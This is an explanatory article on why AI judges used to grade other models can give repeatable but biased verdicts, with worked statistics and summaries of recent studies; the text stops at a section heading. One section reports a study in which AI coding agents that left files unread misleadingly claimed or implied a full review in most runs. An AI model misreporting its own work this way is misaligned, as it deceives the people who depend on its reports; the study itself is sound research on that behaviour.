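# Why an AI judge's verdicts can be stable yet wrong: repeatable errors in model-graded evaluation

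## What does a model judge do, and what do "stable" and "valid" mean?

A model judge is a language model used to grade or compare the outputs of other AI systems. Developers use one when a task has no answer key. No simple program can tell which of two travel articles reads better, for example, and paying people to read thousands of them is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model), and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that range from creative writing to mathematics. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that it has become the dominant way to evaluate language models and cites hundreds of documented deployments.

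Judges' verdicts affect how models are trained and deployed, as well as how they are ranked. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe judges being used to evaluate performance, guide a model's further training, and label or produce data. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists learning from AI feedback among the applications of judges that compare two texts. When verdicts are used for training, their errors pass into the next model. Some teams also use a judge as what Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, calls a deployment gate, where the judge's score determines whether a response passes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) includes safety criteria among the decisions that depend on model evaluations. A wrong ranking can therefore put the weaker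 model into service or support a false safety claim.

### One comparison, from prompt to ranking

Suppose a team wants to know which of two *candidates*, systems X and Y, writes better. The team sends both the same test prompt, such as MT-Bench's request for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and stores the two answers. Settings such as a cap on answer length already matter here.

A script then builds the judge prompt. The template that Zheng and colleagues published contains instructions to be impartial and to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail. The user's question comes next, followed by the two answers under the headings "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". The prompt doesn't include the names X and Y, and the script determines which system becomes A. The judge is supposed to write a short explanation and then give its verdict as the letter A, B or C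 (for a tie) inside double square brackets.

The judge returns ordinary prose. Separate code, the *parser*, has to find the bracketed letter and turn it into a *verdict*, which is a win for X, a win for Y, or a tie. A judge can compare two answers well and still leave no usable verdict because its text lacks the brackets or stops before reaching them. In Zhu's experiment, which used a different template, the parser recovered a full set of verdicts for only 180 of 210 answers. The team needs a rule for handling outputs without a usable verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts parse status and fallback behaviour as components of a judge's reliability, which seems right, since the final ranking depends on them as much as on the judge's comparison.

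The last step is aggregation. If X wins 40 times over 80 prompts, Y wins 28 times and 12 comparisons are ties, counting each tie as half a win gives X a *win rate* of (40 + 6) / 80, or 57.5%, and Y 42.5%. Leaving ties out would give X 40 / 68, or 58.8%. With more than two candidates, Zheng and colleagues average each one's win rate over all its opponents, and sorting by that average yields a ranking. The *evaluation pipeline* is the whole chain from answer generation through judge prompt, judge and parser to aggregation, and readers of a leaderboard usually see only the final number it produces.

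### Comparing, scoring and checking against a reference

The example above is a *pairwise comparison*. A judge can also *score a single answer* on a scale. The 2023 template uses a scale from 1 to 10, while the one reproduced in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses 0 to 100 with no explanation. In *reference-guided grading*, the judge prompt also contains a reference answer, and the judge compares the candidate answer with it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, still presents these formats with sample prompts.

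Pairwise comparison takes many more judgments as candidates are added. The number of pairs among *n* candidates is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so six candidates make 15 pairs and twenty make 190. Scoring avoids that growth, but Zheng and colleagues expected it to miss small differences between answers, and expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise judging is central to collecting preferences for training, while scores suit work that needs an absolute level, such as grading students against a rubric.

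Reference answers help most where an answer is either right or wrong. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 cases under the default prompt. This fell to 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had already produced without seeing the candidates' answers. GPT-4 is long out of date, but its errors show how a judge can fail on a problem it can solve. It could solve at least one of these problems alone, but misjudged the answers because the candidates' mistaken working misled it.

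### Reliability and validity

Consider a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms high. A person who weighs 70 kg steps on it five times and gets 72.1, 71.9, 72.0, 72.1 and 71.9. Each reading has three parts:

reading = true value + systematic error + random error

The *random error* is the scatter of a tenth of a kilogram, which changes sign from one weighing to the next and largely cancels in an average. The *systematic error* is the two kilograms, which has the same size and direction each time and so remains in the average of 72.0.

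*Reliability* is how closely repeated measurements agree with each other, and "stable" is the everyday word for "reliable". *Validity* is how well a measurement reflects what its user wants to measure. This scale is very reliable but is not a valid measure of weight. Chehbouni and colleagues borrow these terms from the social sciences and tie random error to reliability and systematic error to validity.

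Model judges can be wrong in this way. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions from prepared sentences and paired each answer with a checklist of ten claims, so Zhu knew in advance which of the claims each answer contained. The judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, gave credit for 10.4% of the absent claims and missed only 0.1% of the present ones. Its total scores were on average 0.46 points too high on a ten-point scale.

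How much inflated scores matter depends on the decision they inform. If the decision uses a pass mark, too many answers will pass. A ranking can still be correct, just as a scale that adds two kilograms to everyone still puts people in the right order by weight. But an *uneven bias*, a systematic error that affects one candidate in an evaluation more than another, can put them in the wrong order. If the scale added two kilograms only in the morning, a 70 kg person weighed in the morning would appear heavier than a 71 kg person weighed at night, and the same error would occur every day.

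A judge can be free of bias and still not be valid. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which nothing can disturb but which measures nothing. They set two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict must stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and it must change when an edit alters that quality. They also prove that meeting either condition implies nothing about meeting the other. A judge that answered "tie" to everything, for example, would pass every test of stability but fail the second condition. Validity also depends on the criterion, since rewriting a claim in a more casual tone should change a verdict on its tone but not one on its accuracy.

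### Putting numbers on agreement

*Test-retest reliability* is a judge's agreement with itself over repeated runs on the same items. Norman and colleagues measured it with three to five runs per item and turned off response caching so that each run produced a new output. They call it necessary but insufficient. A judge that always picked the first answer would have perfect test-retest reliability.

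Agreement between two different raters needs a correction, since two people who label at random will sometimes coincide. *Cohen's kappa* supplies it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) work through a hypothetical case in which two doctors each classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate.

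| | Second doctor: abnormal | Second doctor: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| First doctor: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

The doctors agree on 17 of 20 recordings, so p_o is 0.85. By chance, they would both choose "abnormal" with probability 0.30 × 0.45 and both choose "normal" with probability 0.70 × 0.55, a total of 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

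The same arithmetic applies to agreement between a judge and a human, where correcting for chance can lower the score drastically. If 90% of answers deserve a pass and a judge passes all of them, it agrees with the right verdict 90% of the time but has a kappa of zero.

For whole rankings, researchers often use *Kendall's tau*. It takes every pair of candidates and asks whether two lists put the pair in the same order:

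τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs)

Kendall's tau runs from −1, for a complete reversal, to 1, for identical lists. Lists with ties need a modified version. Ten candidates form 45 pairs. If a pipeline swaps only the best two, 44 pairs match and one does not, so tau is (44 − 1) / 45, or about 0.96, even though the pipeline picked the wrong winner.

### What the verdicts are checked against

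Kappa and tau compare two sets of results but can't show which set is right. For that, a researcher needs *gold labels*, which are verdicts accepted as correct because human experts gave them or because an objective check, such as running a piece of code, confirmed them. Zhu obtained gold labels a third way, by preparing the answers so that the correct verdicts were known in advance. Zhu then computed a standard consistency coefficient, which needs no gold labels, and got 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free verdicts. The coefficient mostly reflected how varied the answers were and did not show the judge's mistakes. Zhu concludes that any claim about the judge itself requires gold labels or deliberate variation of the judge prompt.

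When a question is a matter of taste, people can disagree about which verdict is correct. The expert labellers on MT-Bench, mostly graduate students, agreed with one another about 81% of the time when both picked a winner, but only 63% to 67% of the time when ties were counted. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators rated legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. They barely agreed on how comprehensive the reasoning was, with an agreement coefficient of 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Yet all three ranked the systems' three configurations in the same order, so people who disagree about single answers may still agree about a ranking.

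Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that human ratings should be the standard. They found that, of three studies validating model judges on the same summarisation benchmark, one didn't define "fluency", another invented its own definition, and the third mixed the benchmark's definition with an irrelevant one. For qualities like fluency, a gold label records what a particular group preferred under particular instructions, and a verdict is "wrong" if it differs from that label. Some errors can be detected without a gold label. If a judge picks a different winner when the same two answers swap places, something other than their quality decided at least one of the verdicts.

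### What counts as a setup artefact

A *setup artefact* is a feature of the pipeline that consistently shifts verdicts in one direction but is unrelated to the quality being judged. Random noise is not an artefact, because it has no direction. A real difference between the candidates is not one either, however small. Length might be an artefact when the judge is comparing accuracy, but a legitimate consideration when it is comparing brevity. A *false winner* is a candidate that the pipeline ranks first because of a setup artefact.

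Artefacts arise in two ways, and the remedies differ. One is a fault in the setup around the judge. For example, if the parser records every unreadable verdict as a win for A, and the script always shows X as A, X collects wins that no judge awarded. A better judge would not remove this fault. The question put to the judge can also be at fault. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) examines a study of AI agents working in teams that meant to count false assertions but counted any contradictory statement, including errors that an agent was only reporting. When the researchers scored labels from three capable judges in the original way, all three reproduced the mistake. The mismatch was more common under one experimental condition than another, so it biased the comparison rather than just adding noise.

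The other source is a bias in the judge that the setup allows to affect one candidate consistently. Suppose the judge slightly favours whichever answer it reads first. Even if every component works as designed, a script that always puts X first turns this bias into votes for X. If the script alternated the order, the bias would hurt X about as often as it helped. A bias towards long answers or a certain writing style is harder to neutralise, because changing the order doesn't change the length or style of X's answers.

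## Why does repeating the evaluation leave the error in place?

A judge's score splits into the same three parts as the reading on the bathroom scale. For the score from run *r*, write

*s_r* = *q* + *b* + *e_r*

where *q* is the answer's true quality on the judge's scale, *b* is the bias and *e_r* is the noise in that run. The noise averages zero over many runs and has variance *v*. The average of *n* independent runs is then

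average = *q* + *b* + (*e_1* + … + *e_n*) / *n*

The sum of *n* independent noise terms, each with variance *v*, has variance *nv*. Dividing a quantity by *n* divides its variance by *n*², so the average noise has variance *v*/*n*, which approaches zero as the number of runs grows. The bias does not change, because adding *n* copies of *b* and dividing by *n* gives *b*. The expected squared error of the average is *b*² + *v*/*n*, so more runs cannot bring it below *b*².

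The usual 95% confidence interval takes no account of this. It extends about 1.96 × √(*v*/*n*) on either side of the average, and *b* appears nowhere in that expression. Suppose an answer deserves 7.0, the bias adds 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.0. The average will then be close to 7.5, with these intervals:

| Runs | 95% interval around 7.5 | Contains the true 7.0? |
|---|---|---|
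| 10 | 6.88 to 8.12 | yes |
| 100 | 7.30 to 7.70 | no |
| 1,000 | 7.44 to 7.56 | no |

With ten runs, the interval around the judge's biased score is still wide enough to include the right value, but with a hundred it is narrow enough to exclude it, so the larger study gives more confidence in a wrong result. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to running more comparisons when leaderboard rankings are unreliable.

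Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, measured the effect in a simulation, where they knew the true strength of all eight candidates. Their five simulated judges had biases related to answer position, length and model family. They fitted a ranking model that ignored those biases and counted how often its 95% intervals contained the true win probabilities. The intervals did so 55.3% of the time with 1,000 judgments, but only 36.3% with 10,000. Without the biases, the same method reached 95.6%, about what 95% intervals should achieve.

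### Which noise a repeat removes

A team can repeat an evaluation by running the judge again on stored answers, by generating new answers, or by adding prompts. These remove different kinds of noise. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, give a formula that separates them. (This is a different Zhu from the one who built the science-answer test.) For *n* prompts, *m* answers per prompt and *K* judges, the variance of a benchmark score is

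prompt variance / *n* + answer variance / (*nm*) + residual variance / (*nmK*) + judge term

The judge term exists because some judges are consistently lenient and others consistently strict. It depends on how many judges the team uses and how many it could have chosen from, but not on *n* or *m*.

Zhu and colleagues estimated these quantities by having five models answer the MT-Bench questions and judge all the answers. For an evaluation of the small model Qwen 2.5 7B with 80 prompts, one answer to each and one judge picked at random, they estimated that the three noise terms total 0.041 and the judge term is 0.947. With 800 prompts, the noise would fall to 0.004, but the judge term would stay at 0.947.

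A team that always uses the same judge will not see that 0.947 as scatter, because its judge is equally lenient or strict in every run. GPT-5.2 gave Qwen's answers an average of 6.09 out of 10 (95% interval ±0.20), while Qwen gave its own answers 8.02 (±0.15). Either result would look precise on its own, but at most one of the intervals can contain the score the answers deserved. The formula also misses any bias common to all five judges, because it measures each judge against their average.

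### Shared bias and uneven bias

A ranking depends on the differences between scores. For candidates X and Y, the difference is

*s_X* − *s_Y* = (*q_X* − *q_Y*) + (*b_X* − *b_Y*) + noise

If the bias is the same for both, the second bracket is zero, which is why the scale that read two kilograms high for everyone still ranked people correctly. But if Y is better by 0.3 points and the judge adds 0.5 to X and 0.1 to Y, it will put X first once the noise has averaged out. In general, the judge wrongly puts X first when *b_X* − *b_Y* is larger than Y's true lead, so a small difference in bias is enough to reverse the ranking when X and Y are close.

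A minor exception occurs at the end of a scale, where a shared bias can erase a lead but can't reverse it. If a bias of one point pushes scores of 9.2 and 9.6 up to the maximum of 10, for example, the candidates tie.

Zhu and colleagues also ran their five models on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated mental-health support sessions scored from 1 to 5. As judges, Llama 3.3 70B gave the five candidates an average of about 4.3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them about 3.2. Yet these two judges and two of the other three ranked the candidates in the same order, so most of the difference in leniency did not affect the ranking. On MT-Bench, three different candidates came first, depending on which of the same five judges scored them. A difference in overall leniency can't produce that result, so either the judges treated particular candidates differently or noise decided some close contests.

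A judge's preference for answers in one position can favour some models over others if the models don't appear in each position equally often. In the MT-Bench data that Katoch and colleagues analysed, claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, appeared second far more often than first, while llama-13b, an early Meta model, had the opposite pattern. Any preference for one position would have helped one of these models and hurt the other. The average preference they estimated was small, and its confidence interval included zero, so the data are better evidence that the schedule was unbalanced than that the ranking was wrong.

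### A worked example: the pull of first place

In a pairwise comparison the judge picks a winner, so the equation has to give a probability instead of a score. The logistic function does this:

logistic(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

It gives 50% when *z* is 0, approaches 100% as *z* rises and approaches 0% as *z* falls. Let *d* be X's true advantage over Y, which is negative if Y is better, and let *b* be the pull of first place. Then

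chance that X wins when X comes first = logistic(*d* + *b*)

chance that X wins when X comes second = logistic(*d* − *b*)

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to model judges and traces the form to a 1977 paper by the statisticians Davidson and Beaver. The value *b* = 0.81 below is only an illustration.

| | X always first | X always second | Average of both orders | No pull (*b* = 0) |
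|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal candidates (*d* = 0) | 69% | 31% | 50% | 50% |
| Y truly better (*d* = −0.4) | 60% | 23% | 42% | 40% |

If two candidates are equally good but the script always puts candidate X first, X wins 69% of comparisons. On 500 prompts, the standard error of that win rate is √(0.69 × 0.31 / 500), or about 2.1 percentage points, so X's result is about nine standard errors above 50%. A statistical test would correctly reject chance as the explanation, but it can't separate the effect of quality from the effect of position. With 5,000 prompts, the gap would be about 29 standard errors even though the candidates are equal.

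Even when Y is better, X wins 60% of the time if it is always shown first. If the team repeated the evaluation with 500 new prompts and kept X first, X would lose its lead only a few times in a million. Always showing Y first would cut X's win rate to 23%, which correctly puts Y ahead but greatly exaggerates its lead. Averaging the two orders also puts Y ahead, with X winning 42% of the time. That is close to the 40% X would get from a judge with no pull toward the first answer, though averaging has limits as a remedy.

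In the equation, X stays ahead as long as *d* + *b* is positive, so Y needs a true advantage of more than 0.81 to win from second place. With an unbiased judge, an advantage of 0.81 would win Y 69% of comparisons. If Y's advantage were any smaller, X would still come out ahead on every rerun.

### What temperature zero and a pinned version fix

Teams commonly take two precautions to make a judge repeatable. They set the model's *temperature* to zero. Temperature controls how much randomness is deliberately added to the model's choice of each next word or word fragment, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. They also *pin* the model, which means requesting a fixed version so that the provider can't replace it with an update between runs.

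Neither precaution makes a hosted model fully repeatable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) lists three likely reasons from earlier work. How a graphics chip rounds numbers can depend on how many requests the provider processes together. Some models send text through different internal components depending on what else is in the queue. Providers also spread requests over different generations of hardware. Ayyagari could observe only the judges' outputs, so the study measured the variation but could not establish which of these caused it.

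Perfect repeatability would remove only *e_r* from the equation. The bias *b* would remain, so the judge would return *q* + *b* every time. Setting the temperature to zero can even strengthen a bias. Suppose a judge answers with a single letter and, when it samples at random, picks the first of two equally good answers 69 times in 100. At temperature zero, it would always choose the most likely letter, so it would pick the first answer every time.

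### What ten reruns showed

Ayyagari tested how much noise remains after both precautions. Four judges graded ten candidates, and each judge ran ten times at temperature zero. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro (the main judge), Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two of the benchmarks, Arena-Hard with 500 prompts and AlpacaEval 2 with 805, compare each candidate's answer with one from a fixed reference model. Ayyagari generated the candidates' answers once and stored them, so only the judge could vary.

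On average, two runs of the main judge gave different verdicts on the same comparison 4.94% of the time on Arena-Hard and 5.29% on AlpacaEval. About 13% of comparisons changed verdict at least once in ten runs, and within that group two runs disagreed about 39% of the time. Yet the same candidates made up the top one, top three and top five in all ten runs on both benchmarks, and no candidate moved from beating the reference to losing to it.

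Averaging explains how both results can be true. When a verdict is either a win or a loss, the chance that two runs disagree is twice the variance of one verdict, so a disagreement rate of 5.29% implies a variance of about 0.026. Dividing by 805 prompts and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 percentage points in a candidate's win rate, assuming that changes are independent across prompts. Noise of that size won't reorder candidates that are several points apart, but it can easily reorder Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, whose win rates on AlpacaEval were 39.6% and 39.3%. The main judge reversed their expected order in 4 of the 10 runs.

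Other judges were less steady in their rankings. Sonnet 4.5 changed 9.71% of verdicts between runs on AlpacaEval, and on Arena-Hard its top three differed in more than half of all pairs of runs. Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts. Ayyagari didn't prevent the provider from returning stored responses to repeated requests, which may have made the judges look more consistent than they are.

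Haiku 4.5 is also the lenient judge in Zhu's science-answer test. Its errors there were almost all in the same direction, while its verdicts in the other study hardly ever changed, though the two studies used different tasks and temperatures.

Rerunning the judge also uses the same prompts. Ayyagari resampled the prompts to see which neighbouring candidates on the Arena-Hard leaderboard the data could separate. For the main judge, it could not separate six of the nine neighbouring pairs. The number was still six after averaging away the judge's own variation, so reruns would not have separated those pairs.

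The identical top sets show that the main judge's noise was small compared with the gaps between the top candidates and the rest. They don't show that the ranking was right, and Ayyagari states that the study did not measure correctness. The ten runs did not change the fixed parts of the setup, which included some answers that a length limit had cut off. The judges also disagreed about parts of the ranking, so if there is one correct order, at least some of these repeatable results must be wrong.

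The main study also fixed the answer order, so the judge read the reference answer first and the candidate's answer second in every comparison. Ayyagari notes that a position preference would not average out and could shift the win rates. In an earlier pilot on 80 prompts, two judges compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with its cheaper version, Flash-Lite, in both orders, and the same model won overall either way. That offers some reassurance, but those two models differ clearly in strength, and position matters most when candidates are close.

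Even though every candidate had the same position, position bias would still affect whether a candidate beats the reference, which is the result that never changed in the reruns. It could also affect the candidates' ranking by win rate, because the same bias changes some win rates more than others. Suppose a judge favours the second answer with a strength of 0.81. Candidate W is much better than the reference on half the prompts and much worse on the other half (*d* = 3 and *d* = −3), so its win rate should be 50%. Candidate Z is slightly worse than the reference on every prompt (*d* = −0.1), so its win rate should be 47.5%. The bias raises W to 54% and Z to 67%, because it decides many close comparisons but few lopsided ones. Z wrongly ranks above W, even though the judge treats both candidates in the same way.

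### A sound use of reruns

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran AI coding agents on tasks that involved reviewing sets of files, and checked the logs to see which files the agent had opened in each run. In 774 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the agent's report and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it or falsely claimed a full review. The researchers counted the last two as misleading, and 80.4% of the 774 runs fell into that group.

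That figure depends on one verdict per run, so an unlucky set of verdicts might have distorted it. Smyth and colleagues checked this by collecting eight verdicts on each of the 774 runs, using identical inputs. All eight agreed in 705 runs, or 91.1%. They then drew one of the eight verdicts at random for each run and repeated this thousands of times. The misleading rate averaged 81.1%, less than a percentage point from the original figure. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report contained a false claim or only an omission, and both count as misleading. The researchers conclude that noise in the judge's sampling did not produce their main result.

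The check can't support any conclusion beyond that one. If the judge too readily classified a vague phrase such as "cross-checked the 240 files" as hiding a gap, it would probably do so in all eight verdicts, and the rate would be too high each time. The study's count of unread files is better protected against errors because it comes from the logs and involves no model judgment. Testing whether the judge correctly distinguishes admissions from omissions would require labels from another source.

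### Why reliability coefficients do not help

Test theory, the branch of statistics behind school and psychological exams, has coefficients that seem to offer a way around repetition. They need only one round of scoring and no gold labels. A common one for yes-or-no items is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20. For a checklist with *K* lines it is

KR-20 = *K* / (*K* − 1) × (1 − sum of the line variances / variance of the total scores)

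The variance of a line is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of answers that get a yes on it. KR-20 is high when answers that get a yes on one line tend to get a yes on the others. For an exam, a high KR-20 suggests the questions measure something in common.

A judge's bias can have the same effect. A judge might ignore the content and give every long answer a yes on all ten lines and every short answer a no. If half the answers are long, each line has a variance of 0.25, and the ten variances add up to 2.5. The totals are all either 10 or 0, so their variance is 25. KR-20 is then 10/9 × (1 − 2.5/25) = 1, the highest possible value, even though the judge measures only length.

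Zhu found that the KR-20 coefficient was almost identical for Haiku 4.5's verdicts (0.5223) and the error-free ones (0.5231), although the judge got 4.72% of its yes-or-no verdicts wrong. The near-match was partly a coincidence. When Zhu added errors to the correct verdicts at the same rates but scattered them at random, the coefficient fell to 0.470 on average. The judge's real errors clustered within particular questions and answers, which brought the coefficient back up. When a judge repeats an error across one answer's checklist, the formula counts it as a real difference between that answer and the others.

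The set of answers matters even more. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing how much the answers differed in quality. A judge with a 10% error rate and another with a 20% error rate got almost the same coefficient, 0.451 and 0.457, because the second one graded a more varied set. Zhu's real data cover one judge and 180 answers to 13 questions, too few to estimate how much judge errors usually move the coefficient. The main argument doesn't depend on that sample, because with a single judge and a single prompt, nothing about the judge varies, so the formula can't separate the judge's contribution from that of the answers.

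Zhu cites a study by Choi and colleagues that treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. The study varied the judge's prompt, but its reliability coefficient still depends on how much the graded samples differ, so a good judge could fall below 0.7 when the answers are similar.

The dependability index, a coefficient designed for pass marks, has a related fault. It also runs from 0 to 1, and it depends on how far scores lie from the pass mark. With a pass mark of four lines out of ten, Zhu's lenient judge got 0.741 and the error-free verdicts got 0.676, probably because the judge's extra credit moved the average total, already above four, further from the mark. With a pass mark of seven, the same extra credit moved the average closer to the mark, and the judge got 0.608 while the error-free verdicts got 0.673.

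## How often is a repeatable judge a wrong one?

Measuring how often a repeatable judge is wrong requires rerunning the judge and comparing its verdicts with independent labels. Few studies report both, and their results vary widely across tasks and judges.

### The same judge on essays and exam questions

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues at Durham University had language models mark physics work that people had also marked (*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, 2026). The repeat test on essays used 60 scripts, each containing five short essays, with marks out of 100. One judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, marked every script six times at temperature zero. The researchers compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

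Without a mark scheme, the judge's rankings from different runs correlated at 0.82 with each other but at only 0.15, on average, with the human ranking. With a mark scheme, the figures were 0.85 and −0.03. The highest correlation with the human ranking in any run was 0.26. Although the order was stable, no script got the same total in all six runs, and some totals varied by as much as 15 marks.

That doesn't prove the judge's order was wrong, because the human ranking was itself very noisy. It came from the average of five markers, and on average any two of them correlated at just 0.054. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of *n* markers who correlate with each other at *r*:

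reliability = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For these five markers it gives about 0.22. Even a judge that perfectly detected whatever quality the markers were all responding to would have an expected correlation of only √0.22, or 0.47, with their average. So DeepSeek-V3.2 repeated its own ranking consistently on a task where experts barely agreed on one.

The essays also show how a judge can come close to human marks without ranking the work as people do. When the prompt included five example scripts with their human marks, the average error of a panel of five judges fell from 13.4 marks to 3.2, less than the 6.8 marks by which two human markers typically differed. But the correlation between the panel's ranking and the human ranking was still only 0.03. The examples showed the judges roughly what mark to expect, and since the average human marks varied little between scripts, a mark near the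 middle was rarely far off.

DeepSeek-V3.2 did much better on questions with definite answers. When it wasn't shown a solution, its marks correlated with human marks at 0.61 on 771 university exam questions and at 0.72 on 1,151 questions from textbooks and English school exams. The other four judges reached 0.63 to 0.69 on the first set and 0.80 to 0.85 on the second. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers, so agreement might be lower on real students' work.

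Yeadon and colleagues also reran DeepSeek-V3.2 five times on the 1,151 questions, with no solution, a correct solution or a deliberately false one in the prompt. The false solutions had faults such as a flipped sign or a number ten times too large.

| Solution in the prompt | Same mark in all five runs | Average error, as a share of available marks | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
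| None | 89.4% | 0.185 | 0.72 |
| Correct | 93.4% | 0.112 | 0.82 |
| False | 89.5% | 0.369 | 0.59 |

With the false solution, the judge's average error was more than three times as large as with the correct one and twice as large as with none. But the judge repeated its marks just as often as it did with no solution, so a team that checked only for repeatability would have had no sign that the setup included a faulty answer key.

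### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran a much broader test in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, labelled with expert preferences, and 350 pairs from JudgeBench, labelled for objective correctness. They also used 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and randomised the order of the two answers.

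Seventeen of the judges also judged the MT-Bench and JudgeBench items repeatedly at temperature zero. The researchers measured test-retest reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic similar to kappa that can compare more than two sets of verdicts. To measure position bias, they showed each MT-Bench pair in both orders and calculated how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The table shows results for six of the judges.

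| Judge | MT-Bench: test-retest | MT-Bench: position bias | MT-Bench: verdicts changed by swapping | JudgeBench: test-retest | JudgeBench: kappa with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 0.979 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 0.915 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 0.978 | 0.841 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.960 | 0.008 | 7.4% | 0.941 | 0.633 |
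| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 0.974 | 0.875 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 0.878 | 0.715 |

Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability on MT-Bench and the highest position bias. It nearly always repeated its verdict when nothing changed, but it changed almost one verdict in five when the two answers swapped places. MiniMax M2.7 changed nearly as many, but its low position bias suggests that its changes favoured each position about equally often, and its lower reliability suggests that many were ordinary noise.

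Qwen's reported position bias of 0.192 seems too large if it measures how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50%. A judge that picks the same answer in both orders gives each position one win, so only changed verdicts can move that share. If 18.9% of verdicts change, the share can move by at most 9.5 points, about half the reported figure. The figure may instead be the difference between the shares of changed verdicts favouring each position, or it may include ties. The share of changed verdicts is easier to interpret and also shows that Qwen depended heavily on order.

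Most of the stable judges didn't have a large position bias. Of the eight judges with a test-retest reliability above 0.95 on MT-Bench, six had a position bias below 0.06. The other two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were above 0.10. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were very stable and nearly free of position bias.

Low position bias on MT-Bench didn't guarantee correct verdicts elsewhere. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were among those six, yet on JudgeBench they picked the correct answer only 67.6% and 66.4% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Swapping the order of the answers on these harder pairs changed 38% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 25% of Llama's, so a position test on easy items may miss a problem that appears on difficult ones.

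JudgeBench provides the most direct comparison of stability with correctness because its labels don't depend on taste. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same test-retest reliability there (0.979 and 0.978), but Qwen picked the correct answer 64.5% of the time and Gemini 96.4%. Across the 17 judges, reliability and kappa on JudgeBench correlate at about 0.3, or about 0.6 without Qwen. Stronger models tend to be steadier, but the steadiest judge on JudgeBench was one of the least accurate.

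### How far judges moved between benchmarks

A judge's rank also depended on the benchmark. The largest change in Norman and colleagues' full table was 15 places, by Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Some passages of the paper give the largest change as 14. MiniMax M2.7 moved the other way, from seventeenth to fifth. Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places between some pair of benchmarks. In the table, only Gemini 3.1 Pro is in the top three on all three benchmarks. The paper's text also includes Claude Opus 4.6, but the table puts it fourth on RewardBench.

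The judges' close scores on MT-Bench explain part of this movement. All 21 had a kappa between 0.376 and 0.511, and only 0.03 separated fifth place from fifteenth. On JudgeBench the range was 0.271 to 0.875. Llama's fifth place on MT-Bench therefore wasn't strong evidence of quality, but its poor result on JudgeBench is clear. The benchmarks also measure different abilities. A judge can predict which answer people will like without recognizing which one is correct.

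### Why kappa was so much lower than raw agreement

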